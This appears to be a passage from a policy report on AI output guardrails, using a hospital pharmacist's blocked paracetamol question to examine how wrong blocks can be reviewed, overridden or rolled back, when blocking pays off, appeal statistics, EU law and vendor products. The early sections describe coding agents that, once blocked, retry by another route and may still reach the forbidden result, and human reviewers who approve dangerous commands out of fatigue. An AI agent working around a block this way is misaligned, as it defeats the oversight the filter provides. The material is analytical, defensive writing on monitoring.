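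Another approach is to let the agent continue by a different route. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter on the actions of its coding agent. When the filter blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run. Anthropic says that with this design, a wrong block usually leads to one retry.

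Being able to undo a wrong block matters because long tasks give a filter many chances to be wrong. In a test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic's filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If mistakes were independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block.

Retrying is also risky because the agent may reach the forbidden result another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try something else, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Ending the run stops this but leaves the completed steps in place. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also limits retries, but then alerts a person and passes on the full task history, which shows what may need repair.

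### Ways to undo a block, and the risks they add

#### Holding the answer for a reviewer

The hospital can hold the blocked answer instead of discarding it, so that a reviewer can release it or confirm the block. The risk is delay. At two minutes each, reviewing the 1,094 daily blocks in the earlier example would take about 36 hours, which is the daily work of four to five full-time reviewers. If blocks arrive faster than reviewers can judge them, the wait grows every day. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) therefore presents an algorithm that accounts for delay when selecting which social media posts to send to human moderators.

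Careless releases are harder to notice. A reviewer who clicked "release" every time would be correct in about 91% of cases but would let through all 95 violations the filter had caught.

People fall into the habit of approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. The researchers replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its filter. But Anthropic's real users also approve 97% of the agent's requests.

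More review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the filter sent this reviewer 64% of an agent's actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the filter sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it shows how extra review could backfire but doesn't measure how often that happens.

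Better information would help reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them, partly because requests showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A hospital reviewer should see the full answer, the rule that blocked it, the reason for the block and the asker's role.

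A second model can review a block in seconds. Anthropic's coding filter runs a fast first check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that re-examines whatever the first flagged. The second check cut wrong blocks from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. But it also released some correct blocks, so the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of only 52 real cases.

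#### Letting the user override the block

The person asking can review a block fastest. Hospitals already let clinicians open restricted patient records in an emergency, which they call "breaking the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the usual conditions: the clinician must state a reason, the system logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards. Similarly, the pharmacist could press "Show anyway", type "checking whether a patient needs the antidote" and get the answer at once.

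An easy override can become routine. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the emergency override too often for it to count as an exception. The log was too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to realistically check it for misuse.

Drug warnings show the same problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 cases in which clinicians overrode a warning about interacting drugs, and judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. The most common reason given was the menu option "will monitor as recommended", and clinicians typed an explanation only 18 times. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of medication alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%.

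If 91% of a filter's blocks are wrong, careful staff will override most of them, so a high override rate doesn't prove that staff are careless. The problem is overriding the correct ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study that found 16.5 instances of actual or potential harm from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

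The person a self-harm rule is meant to protect could also be the one who overrides the block. Limiting the override to clinical logins reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a pharmacist can also be in crisis. Prompt review of the logged reasons might bring help, but the person will already have seen the answer.

#### Exceptions with an expiry date

Releasing the same question by hand every day makes little sense, so the hospital could let dosing questions from pharmacy logins through for 90 days. The risk is that this exemption also lets through requests nobody meant to allow, such as one that only looks clinical.

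An exception's end date matters because people add exceptions when a block annoys them and may never remove those exceptions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these permissions covered any script in a common programming language, which allows almost anything.

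An exemption can also expire at a bad moment, such as a Sunday night when nobody is on duty to renew it, and the wrong block then returns. The system should warn the exemption's owner before it expires and show how often staff have used it. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* has a designated team set when emergency access to patient records starts and ends, so each exception has an owner.

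#### Versioned policies

If the hospital keeps every earlier version of its policy, threshold and guard model, it can restore a version that worked. Undoing September's change to the self-harm threshold, for example, would let the paracetamol answer through. It would also let through every violation that scores between 0.7 and 0.85, and someone may have lowered the threshold to catch those.

A new version of a guardrail often handles some inputs better and others worse than the old one. After the testing company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's coding filter, Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company that rolled back to recover the 2% would lose the larger gain. Correcting the particular rule is usually better than rolling back, except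 in emergencies.

A restored threshold also has to match the guard model it is used with. A score of 0.7 from one version of the model may mean something different from 0.7 in the next, so restoring an old threshold without its model can create a combination that nobody has tested.

#### Observe-only trials

The hospital can avoid some wrong blocks by first running a new rule in observe-only mode, which logs what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends trying safe, borderline and risky conversations in this mode before turning on blocking. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* used a similar method for its control group, logging alerts without showing them to clinicians.

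A silent trial lets violations through. If the hospital had no other filter, the 95 violations that the example filter catches each day would add up to 1,330 in two weeks. Keeping the old rule in force while the new one runs silently avoids most of this. A silent trial also can't show how people react to a block, such as whether they reword the question, ask for a review or give up.

AI in Testing Daily also recommends simulating a failure of the guardrail service, and says the assistant should then stop instead of sending unchecked answers. That is sensible for safety, but it means an outage blocks every answer. Reviewers who depend on the same service couldn't release any of them, so the hospital needs a separate route to urgent information.

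### Does reversibility justify blocking more?

One argument for blocking in doubtful cases is that the hospital can release an answer it wrongly blocked, but can't take back an answer that helped someone harm themselves. Whether the filter should block in these cases depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer breaks the policy, *C* the cost of a wrong block and *L* the loss from a missed violation. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Letting the answer through has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

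*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

This is a standard rule in cost-sensitive decision theory, the subject of *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to security alerts. It weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, so the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Suppose a missed violation at the hospital causes 99 times as much loss as a wrong block, so *C* = 1, *L* = 99 and the cut-off is 1%. By this standard, the example filter is well worth having, even though 91% of its blocks are wrong. Its 95 correct blocks prevent a loss of 9,405, while its 999 wrong ones cause a loss of 999.

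If reversal recovers a share *r* of the cost of a wrong block, only (1 − *r*)*C* remains, and the cut-off becomes

(1 − *r*)*C*/[(1 − *r*)*C* + *L*].

When reversing a wrong block recovers 80% of the loss, the cut-off for blocking is 0.2/99.2, or about 0.2%. The argument for blocking generously is partly right, because a lower cut-off is justified when wrong blocks do less harm.

But far more requests have a small chance of breaking the policy than a large one, so lowering the cut-off can block many more requests. Suppose the example filter now uses the 1% cut-off, and 1,600 requests a day have a 0.2% to 1% chance of breaking the policy, with an average of 0.25%. Blocking them would catch 4 of the 5 violations that the filter misses and add 1,596 wrong blocks. The table shows the daily cost, before counting reviewers' time.

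| Cut-off | Share of *C* recovered | Missed violations | Wrong blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 5 | 999 | 1,494 |
| 1% | 80% | 5 | 999 | 695 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 1 | 2,595 | 618 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 | 2,595 | 1,397 |

In this example, quick reversal saves 799 at the existing cut-off, and the lower cut-off saves only another 77. With the lower cut-off, reviewers have to judge 2,694 blocks a day instead of 1,094. If each extra review costs 5% as much as a wrong block, the additional saving is gone. If the longer queue cuts the recovered share from 80% to 50%, the total cost doubles.

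The size of the increase depends on the invented spread of requests, but real filters have the same trade-off. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested guards on agents' actions and compared blocking only at the highest warning level with also blocking at lower levels. For the untrained starting version of the guard, the stricter setting cut successful attacks from 19.6% to 3.2% but raised wrong blocks from 3.6% to 14.6%. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, wrong blocks rose from 2.0% to 18.4%.

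The argument also fails when people don't contest wrong blocks. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that only 11.5% of private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve a treatment led to an appeal, although 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. If hospital staff contested wrong blocks that rarely, reversal could undo at most 11.5% of the harm from those blocks, even if every challenge succeeded immediately. The cut-off would then fall only from 1% to about 0.9%. So a company that defends a strict filter by pointing to its appeals process should show how many wrong blocks the process reverses.

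Sometimes a wrong block can't be undone. If withholding an urgent answer could do as much harm as missing a violation, *C* equals *L* and the cut-off is 50%. The loss from a missed violation can also be small, as when hospital staff could look up the same dose in a reference book. If *L* is only 4 times *C*, the cut-off is 20%. Blocked answers in the example break the policy about 9% of the time, which is below both cut-offs, so the filter should let a typical one through. A hospital may therefore need different cut-offs for urgent clinical questions and everything else.

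Finally, the rule needs a probability, and a guard's score usually isn't one. The paracetamol answer's score of 0.8 doesn't mean it had an 80% chance of breaking the policy. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which uses a similar cost model for filtering documents, identifies the assumption that scores are probabilities as the one that fails in deployment, because developers adjust the scores for one base rate and companies use them at another. The hospital would have to review samples to find out how often answers with each score break its policy. Until then, it can't tell whether a threshold of 0.7 is too high or too low.

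### Account bans and overturned appeals

Anthropic's published figures on appeals cover account bans, not blocked answers. The table combines its figures for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) with those for the following six months. The third row comes from its January update (Anthropic, 2026) and the fourth from its July update (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
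|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

A ban removes a person's access to the whole service rather than withholding one answer, as a block does. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for a ban, but also breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location, neither of which need involve a filter judging any text. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes its real-time classifiers separately from its actions against accounts. The pharmacist could have twenty requests wrongly blocked in a week, keep the account and never appear in these figures.

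A late reversal is also less useful for a blocked answer than for a blocked account. A person who gets an account back after two weeks can start using it again, but the answer about the overdose would come too late to help. Anthropic publishes no decision times with its appeal figures, and says on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal.

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026, while the number of bans grew almost eightfold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, reviewed appeals more carefully or received appeals from a different mix of people. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

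The 10.6% figure covers only bans that were appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong. The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans in the period. That would be the error rate if reviewers judged every appeal correctly and everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the rate would be 10.6%. It could be higher still if people with good grounds for appeal tended to give up. Some appeals concern bans from an earlier period, so even the 0.4% figure is approximate.

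Overturn rates also depend on who decides and under what rules. According to the European Commission, online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed to them. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews such disputes, disagreed with the platforms in 59% of the cases where it could see the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The platforms and the Centre reviewed different cases, so the gap doesn't measure how lenient platforms are towards themselves.

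The Appeals Centre's first report shows that it overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that this included cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content. A default ruling doesn't show that the platform's decision was wrong. To measure how often its bans are wrong, Anthropic would need reviewers to judge a random sample of all of them, including the roughly 11 million from early 2026 that nobody appealed.

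## What laws and standards require

If the hospital is in the European Union, none of the main EU laws on AI, online platforms and personal data (as of December 2026) clearly requires it to tell the pharmacist that a filter blocked the answer, or to release the answer. The pharmacist can probably demand a copy of the log entry about the block, but the hospital may take a month to supply it.

Some laws impose duties similar to transparency, explainability and reversibility, but mostly outside enterprise AI guardrails. The Digital Services Act gives users of social networks notice, reasons and an appeal. Starting in December 2027, the AI Act will require logs and a way to override outputs, but only in systems it classes as high-risk.

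### The AI Act's duties and their start dates

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), or because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or protects the safety of one (Annex I).

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. They did so mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

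| Provision | Duty for a high-risk system | Start for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system records events automatically | December 2027 |
| Article 13 | The provider tells the deployer about accuracy, limitations and how to interpret outputs | December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The people overseeing the system can override its outputs | December 2027 |
| Article 26 | The deployer appoints competent overseers, keeps logs and informs affected people | December 2027 |
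| Article 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people they affect | August 2026, but see below |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't list the fields that most systems must log, so a company might comply without storing the withheld answer or the threshold for blocking it. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, says otherwise. A hospital that deletes the full text of blocked content after 90 days could therefore be in breach if that text counts as part of the log.

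Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring reversibility, because human overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. However, that power belongs to whoever the deployer appoints, and the article sets no deadline for using it. The power is also less useful when the system refuses to answer. An overseer can disregard a refusal to give a dose, for example, but that doesn't provide the dose unless the system has kept the withheld answer.

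Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives an affected person the right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer takes based on an Annex III system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

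The 2026 amendment didn't postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which has applied since August. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so the right doesn't yet cover any system. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. No court is known to have ruled on this.

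The high-risk duties will apply to a system already in use before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which may matter for a public hospital.

### Whether a filter inherits the duties of the system around it

A guard model by itself probably fits the Act's definition of an AI system, because it infers a verdict from the text it receives. A keyword rule like Aletheia's probably doesn't, because people wrote every step. But Annex III doesn't list filtering a chat assistant's answers, so the duties would usually apply to a filter only if they apply to the system it belongs to.

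The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. A part would stay outside the combined system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence the individual case.

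Suppose an assistant suggests which emergency patients a nurse should see first, a use that the draft expressly treats as high-risk, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. An output filter deletes a sentence saying that a patient may have taken an overdose, and the nurse puts that patient lower in the queue. Because the filter changed what the nurse knew, the Commission's reasoning implies that the logs and the power to override should cover the filter as well as the model. If Article 86 applies, an explanation to the patient that left out the deletion would be incomplete.

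A vendor could reply that filtering is a "narrow procedural task", one of the four grounds for exemption explained in DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). That argument might work for a filter that removes duplicate files, but it is much weaker for one that selects which clinical facts reach a nurse. Under the draft, an exemption for one module also doesn't help if the whole system shapes the decision. However, the draft's paragraphs on combined systems don't discuss guardrails. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

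If the filter does inherit the duties, its supplier has obligations too. Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information, technical access and help it needs to meet its own duties. That could include the version numbers, scores and withheld text that auditors otherwise struggle to get from vendors. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so a hospital that downloads an open guard model may have to investigate it without the supplier's help.

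### Whether a general workplace assistant escapes

Answering a pharmacist's question about a drug isn't on the Annex III list. The list is exhaustive, and its health care uses include evaluating emergency calls and prioritising emergency patients. According to Osborne Clarke, tools for managing appointments, identifying patients or transcribing emergency calls fall outside it.

A general assistant can still be classed as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, a system's purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertising. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would class it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples promote them. DLA Piper thinks providers may find this hard to meet, because many advertise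 their assistants for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

If a provider marketed its assistant too broadly, the whole system might be high-risk, even in a hospital that used it only to look up drug facts. Article 14 could therefore cover the pharmacist's block without anyone intending it. Article 86 still wouldn't apply, because the hospital made no decision about the pharmacist.

If the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses and the hospital uses the assistant for triage anyway, the hospital may take on the provider's duties. "Provider" also has a broader meaning in the Act than in this report, so a hospital that builds an assistant on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name may be the assistant's legal provider from the start.

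The Act's transparency rules apply to most assistants, whatever their risk class. According to the law firm Reed Smith, these rules have covered AI that interacts directly with people since 2 August 2026. Users must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The rule does not require a notice when a filter withholds an answer.

### A new ban that encourages blocking

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system wasn't designed for this can still break the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The introduction to the amending regulation lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as a possible safeguard.

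Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that people report to them. The ban does not require them to correct wrong blocks, although a crude filter would catch some lawful uses. The regulation's examples of lawful uses include medical anatomical simulations and mammograms. Because the ban exposes providers to fines for letting prohibited images through but not for blocking lawful ones, they have a reason to set blocking thresholds low. A deployer that needs images that the filter might wrongly block should agree on an exception before it buys the system.

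### When the assistant is a medical device

A self-harm filter fits the AI Act's amended definition of a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm to people's health. This makes it high-risk only if it is part of a product covered by Annex I that needs an outside safety assessment. For a hospital, that product is most likely a medical device.

Whether the assistant is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A tool for looking up general facts about drugs usually isn't one, but a tool that works out whether a particular patient needs an antidote probably is. The pharmacist's question about toxic doses could serve either purpose, which makes the distinction hard to apply.

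For medical devices, wrong blocks would count among the malfunctions that can make a component safety-relevant, because the European Commission's draft includes false positives. The draft gives preventing "a protective response" as an example of endangering someone. A block that delayed an antidote would fit that description, but one that only sent someone to a reference book would probably be an inconvenience, which the draft excludes.

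The AI Act's duties for these products start in August 2028, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies. Manufacturers must investigate serious incidents, report them to the authorities (generally within 15 days) and take corrective action. A hospital that makes a device for its own use is exempt from many of the rules if it meets conditions that include reviewing experience from clinical use and correcting problems. These duties could lead to a rollback or a better filter, but they don't entitle the pharmacist to the withheld answer.

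### The Digital Services Act as a model

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content. It comes closer than the AI Act to combining transparency, explainability and reversibility, and it applies them to ordinary moderation decisions as well as dangerous ones.

Article 17 covers hosting services, which store content for their users. If a service removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends the account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must generally send the user a statement of reasons containing:

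- what it restricted, and for how long
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or the term that it applied, and why the content broke it
- how the user can challenge the decision

On platforms that show content to the public, users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. It must also reverse a mistake without undue delay. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result.

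The DSA also requires services that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. A hospital that adopted these rules would give the pharmacist much more than "I can't help with that". It would need far shorter deadlines, because 90 days is too long for someone treating an overdose. The DSA also doesn't test whether the stated reason is faithful.

#### How useful the statements have been

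Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined about 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's records.

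In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but concluded that the database's structure left platforms much discretion over what to disclose.

Both studies cover the first few months, and the Commission has since revised the reporting format. They also assess the database rather than the messages that users received, which may contain more detail. But even a better format would still leave out the moderated posts, so a researcher could see that a platform cited a rule against harassment but couldn't judge whether the post was harassment. Similarly, an auditor with only the category names from the hospital's log couldn't judge whether the categories were applied correctly.

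Platforms reverse many of the decisions that users appeal. Even an imperfect statement of reasons can contribute to these reversals by showing users that there is something to contest.

#### Why most company assistants fall outside it

The DSA's duty to give reasons covers content that a user provided and the service stores, but the paracetamol answer came from a model and the pharmacist never posted it. The complaint and dispute rules apply only to platforms that spread content to the public, whereas the hospital's assistant answers one member of staff at a time. An internal tool for employees is also unlikely to count as a commercial online service that the DSA regulates.

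The 2026 amendment to the AI Act anticipates AI systems that qualify as very large online platforms or search engines, or form part of one. The provider of a public assistant where users share conversations or publish their own chatbots could have to give reasons for removing that content. But it wouldn't clearly have to give reasons for withholding an answer that nobody had posted.

### Data protection law and automated decisions

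The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the hospital because its log links questions to named staff. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When the GDPR permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view on the decision and contest it.

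The paracetamol block was fully automatic, so the question would be whether its effect was significant enough. Losing one answer that is also in a reference book probably isn't. The answer would be different if the hospital used repeated self-harm flags to suspend a pharmacist's access or refer them for a fitness-to-work assessment.

X's automated systems made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find after he shared an article about a proposed EU law on child abuse material. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X hadn't given him adequate reasons under the DSA. In a parallel case under the GDPR, the court treated the hidden restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account professionally. The pharmacist also uses the assistant for work, but one missing answer is a much smaller restriction than reduced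 visibility for a whole account.

If a block did have a significant effect, a 2023 Court of Justice ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA would matter. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a hospital's guardrail vendor might not escape responsibility by saying that it only supplied a score and the hospital chose the threshold.

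In the 2025 case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result could meet this requirement, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

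"Actually applied" comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations, and a plausible rationale written afterwards by a second model might not meet that requirement. The court's other suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This resembles the earlier proposal to show sensitive details to an auditor but not to every user.

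#### The right to see the log

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, whether or not anyone made an automated decision about them. In the 2017 case *Nowak*, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A log entry that links a named pharmacist to a question, a self-harm category and a score of 0.8 looks similar.

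The pharmacist could therefore ask for that entry and would probably get the question, the category and the score. They might not get the withheld answer, because a general statement about paracetamol contains no information about the pharmacist. The hospital normally has one month to reply. The pharmacist can use an access request to find out afterwards that a filter acted, but only if they already suspect it and the hospital has kept the record.

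### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is broad enough to cover a guardrail in any organisation, whatever the level of risk. It recommends that organisations document risks to transparency, explain the model, give users a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and be able to override or switch off a system that isn't working as intended.

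The framework therefore addresses all three requirements, but it leaves the organisation to decide what is adequate. A hospital could follow it by providing a feedback form that someone reads once a month. It sets no deadline for releasing a blocked answer and no test that an explanation has to pass.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it is designed for certification by an outside auditor. Its reference controls include event logs, information for users and a way for people to report harmful effects. An organisation chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and must justify any it leaves out.

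A certificate shows that an auditor found a working process for managing AI within a stated scope. The scope might not include the guardrail, and the auditor doesn't have to measure how many of its blocks are wrong. A hospital choosing a vendor should ask for the scope and the list of selected controls as well as the certificate. Both documents are much more useful when a contract turns their general aims into specific promises, such as "reviewers will decide urgent clinical blocks within ten minutes".

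### What the pharmacist and the hospital can demand

The table applies these rules to the paracetamol block in December 2026, assuming the assistant is an ordinary reference tool and not a medical device.

| Demand | Pharmacist | Hospital, if the provider runs the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a filter acted | No clear right | Whatever the contract promises |
| The reason | Probably the logged category and score, on request | Help with answering the pharmacist's request, and anything else in the contract |
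| Release of the answer | No right | Whatever the contract promises |
| Correction of the filter | A complaint, with no right to a particular fix | Whatever the contract promises |

Under the GDPR, if the provider processes staff questions on the hospital's behalf, their contract must require the provider to help the hospital with access requests and to allow audits. Those audits concern data protection, so the hospital can't count on using them to measure the filter's error rate.

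If the hospital runs the filter itself, it has no outside provider to appeal to. Neither the AI Act nor the DSA prevents it from showing a notice, keeping the withheld answer and letting the medicines safety officer release it. The pharmacist's best recourse is then the hospital's own policy, and perhaps an employment agreement that covers workplace software.

The pharmacist and the hospital can also complain to the national authority that supervises the AI Act. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may do so, according to the law firm Steptoe. A wrong block in an ordinary assistant doesn't break the Act, so the complaint would need some other ground.

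The position improves in December 2027 only if the assistant counts as high-risk. The hospital would then be entitled to information about accuracy and to a system that its overseers can override. The pharmacist would benefit if those overseers overrode it quickly, but would still have no personal right to be told the dose. A hospital that wants its staff to have that right must write it into its own rules and into its contract with any provider whose filter can withhold an answer.

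## Guardrail products that the customer configures

Because the law leaves most of these matters to contracts and settings, what the pharmacist gets depends largely on which guardrail the hospital buys and how it sets it up. Five common choices leave most of the rules to the customer:

- Amazon Bedrock Guardrails belongs to Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out language models.
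- Microsoft's content filters come with the OpenAI models that it sells through Azure and its Foundry platform.
- Google Cloud's Model Armor checks text for Google's Gemini models or for anyone else's.
- NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is open-source software that a company can run itself.
- Llama Guard is a guard model that anyone can download from Meta. A company can run it behind a gateway, which is software that passes requests between applications and models.

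These products can provide much of what the pharmacist, the administrator and the auditor need, but the hospital has to turn on a good deal of it. Some gaps would remain whatever settings the hospital chose.

### How the products compare

| Question | Bedrock | Microsoft | Model Armor | NeMo Guardrails | Llama Guard and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the rule? | Category or topic | Category | Filter | On request | Category |
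| Gives a score? | Low, medium or high; a number in a newer API | Safe, low, medium or high | Match or no match at a chosen level | Depends on the check | The hospital can calculate one |
| Shows the offending text? | Only for word lists and personal data | Not for harm categories | Not for harm categories | Depends on the check | No |
| Records the version? | Settings but not guard model | Guardrail's name | Can log changes to settings | Up to the hospital | Up to the hospital |
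| Logs the text? | If switched on | If the hospital saves it | If switched on | If the hospital saves it | Depends on the gateway |
| How long? | The hospital decides | The hospital decides | The hospital decides | The hospital decides | The hospital decides |
| Observe-only mode? | Yes | Full version needs approval | Yes | Separate checking service | In some gateways |
| Who can switch a filter off? | The hospital | The hospital, with Microsoft's approval | The hospital, except for child safety | The hospital | The hospital |
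| Can staff release one answer? | If the hospital keeps it | If the hospital's software does the blocking | If the hospital's software does the blocking | If the hospital keeps it | If the hospital keeps it |
| Vendor publishes wrong-block rates? | Only indirectly | None known | None known | Depends on the guard model | Outside tests exist |

Microsoft's filter has a self-harm category, which fits the pharmacist's case. For each category, Microsoft returns a severity level and whether the filter acted. The hospital's software can also distinguish a block by the filter from a refusal by the main model, because Microsoft sends an error that mentions the filter when it blocks a question and ends the answer with the status "content_filter" when it blocks an answer.

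In Microsoft's asynchronous streaming mode, text can reach the user before the check finishes. Microsoft guarantees only that a warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so the pharmacist might read the dose and then see the answer stop.

Users could easily mistake NeMo's default refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that," for the main model's own. According to NVIDIA, the hospital's software has to request a log to identify which check triggered the refusal. NVIDIA also says that `explain()`, an older command for getting a summary, fails on NeMo's newer engine. A hospital that relies on this command could lose its explanations when it changes engines, until someone rewrites the code that calls it.

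Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives a more informative example. The message for a blocked prompt lists the filters that matched and shows that the block came from a "floor setting", a minimum that an organisation sets for its projects. An administrator could tell from this message why the prompt was blocked and which layer blocked it. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* shows that an application calling Model Armor directly gets a plainer result, a match or no match for each filter.

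### The pharmacist's block in Bedrock's format

Bedrock's content filters cover insults, hate, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, but have no separate category for self-harm. The hospital would probably add self-harm as a "denied topic", a subject the customer forbids.

Suppose the hospital's software sends the finished paracetamol answer to Bedrock for checking. The answer matches both the self-harm topic and the violence filter. The table uses fields from AWS's *apply_guardrail*, with invented values.

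| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
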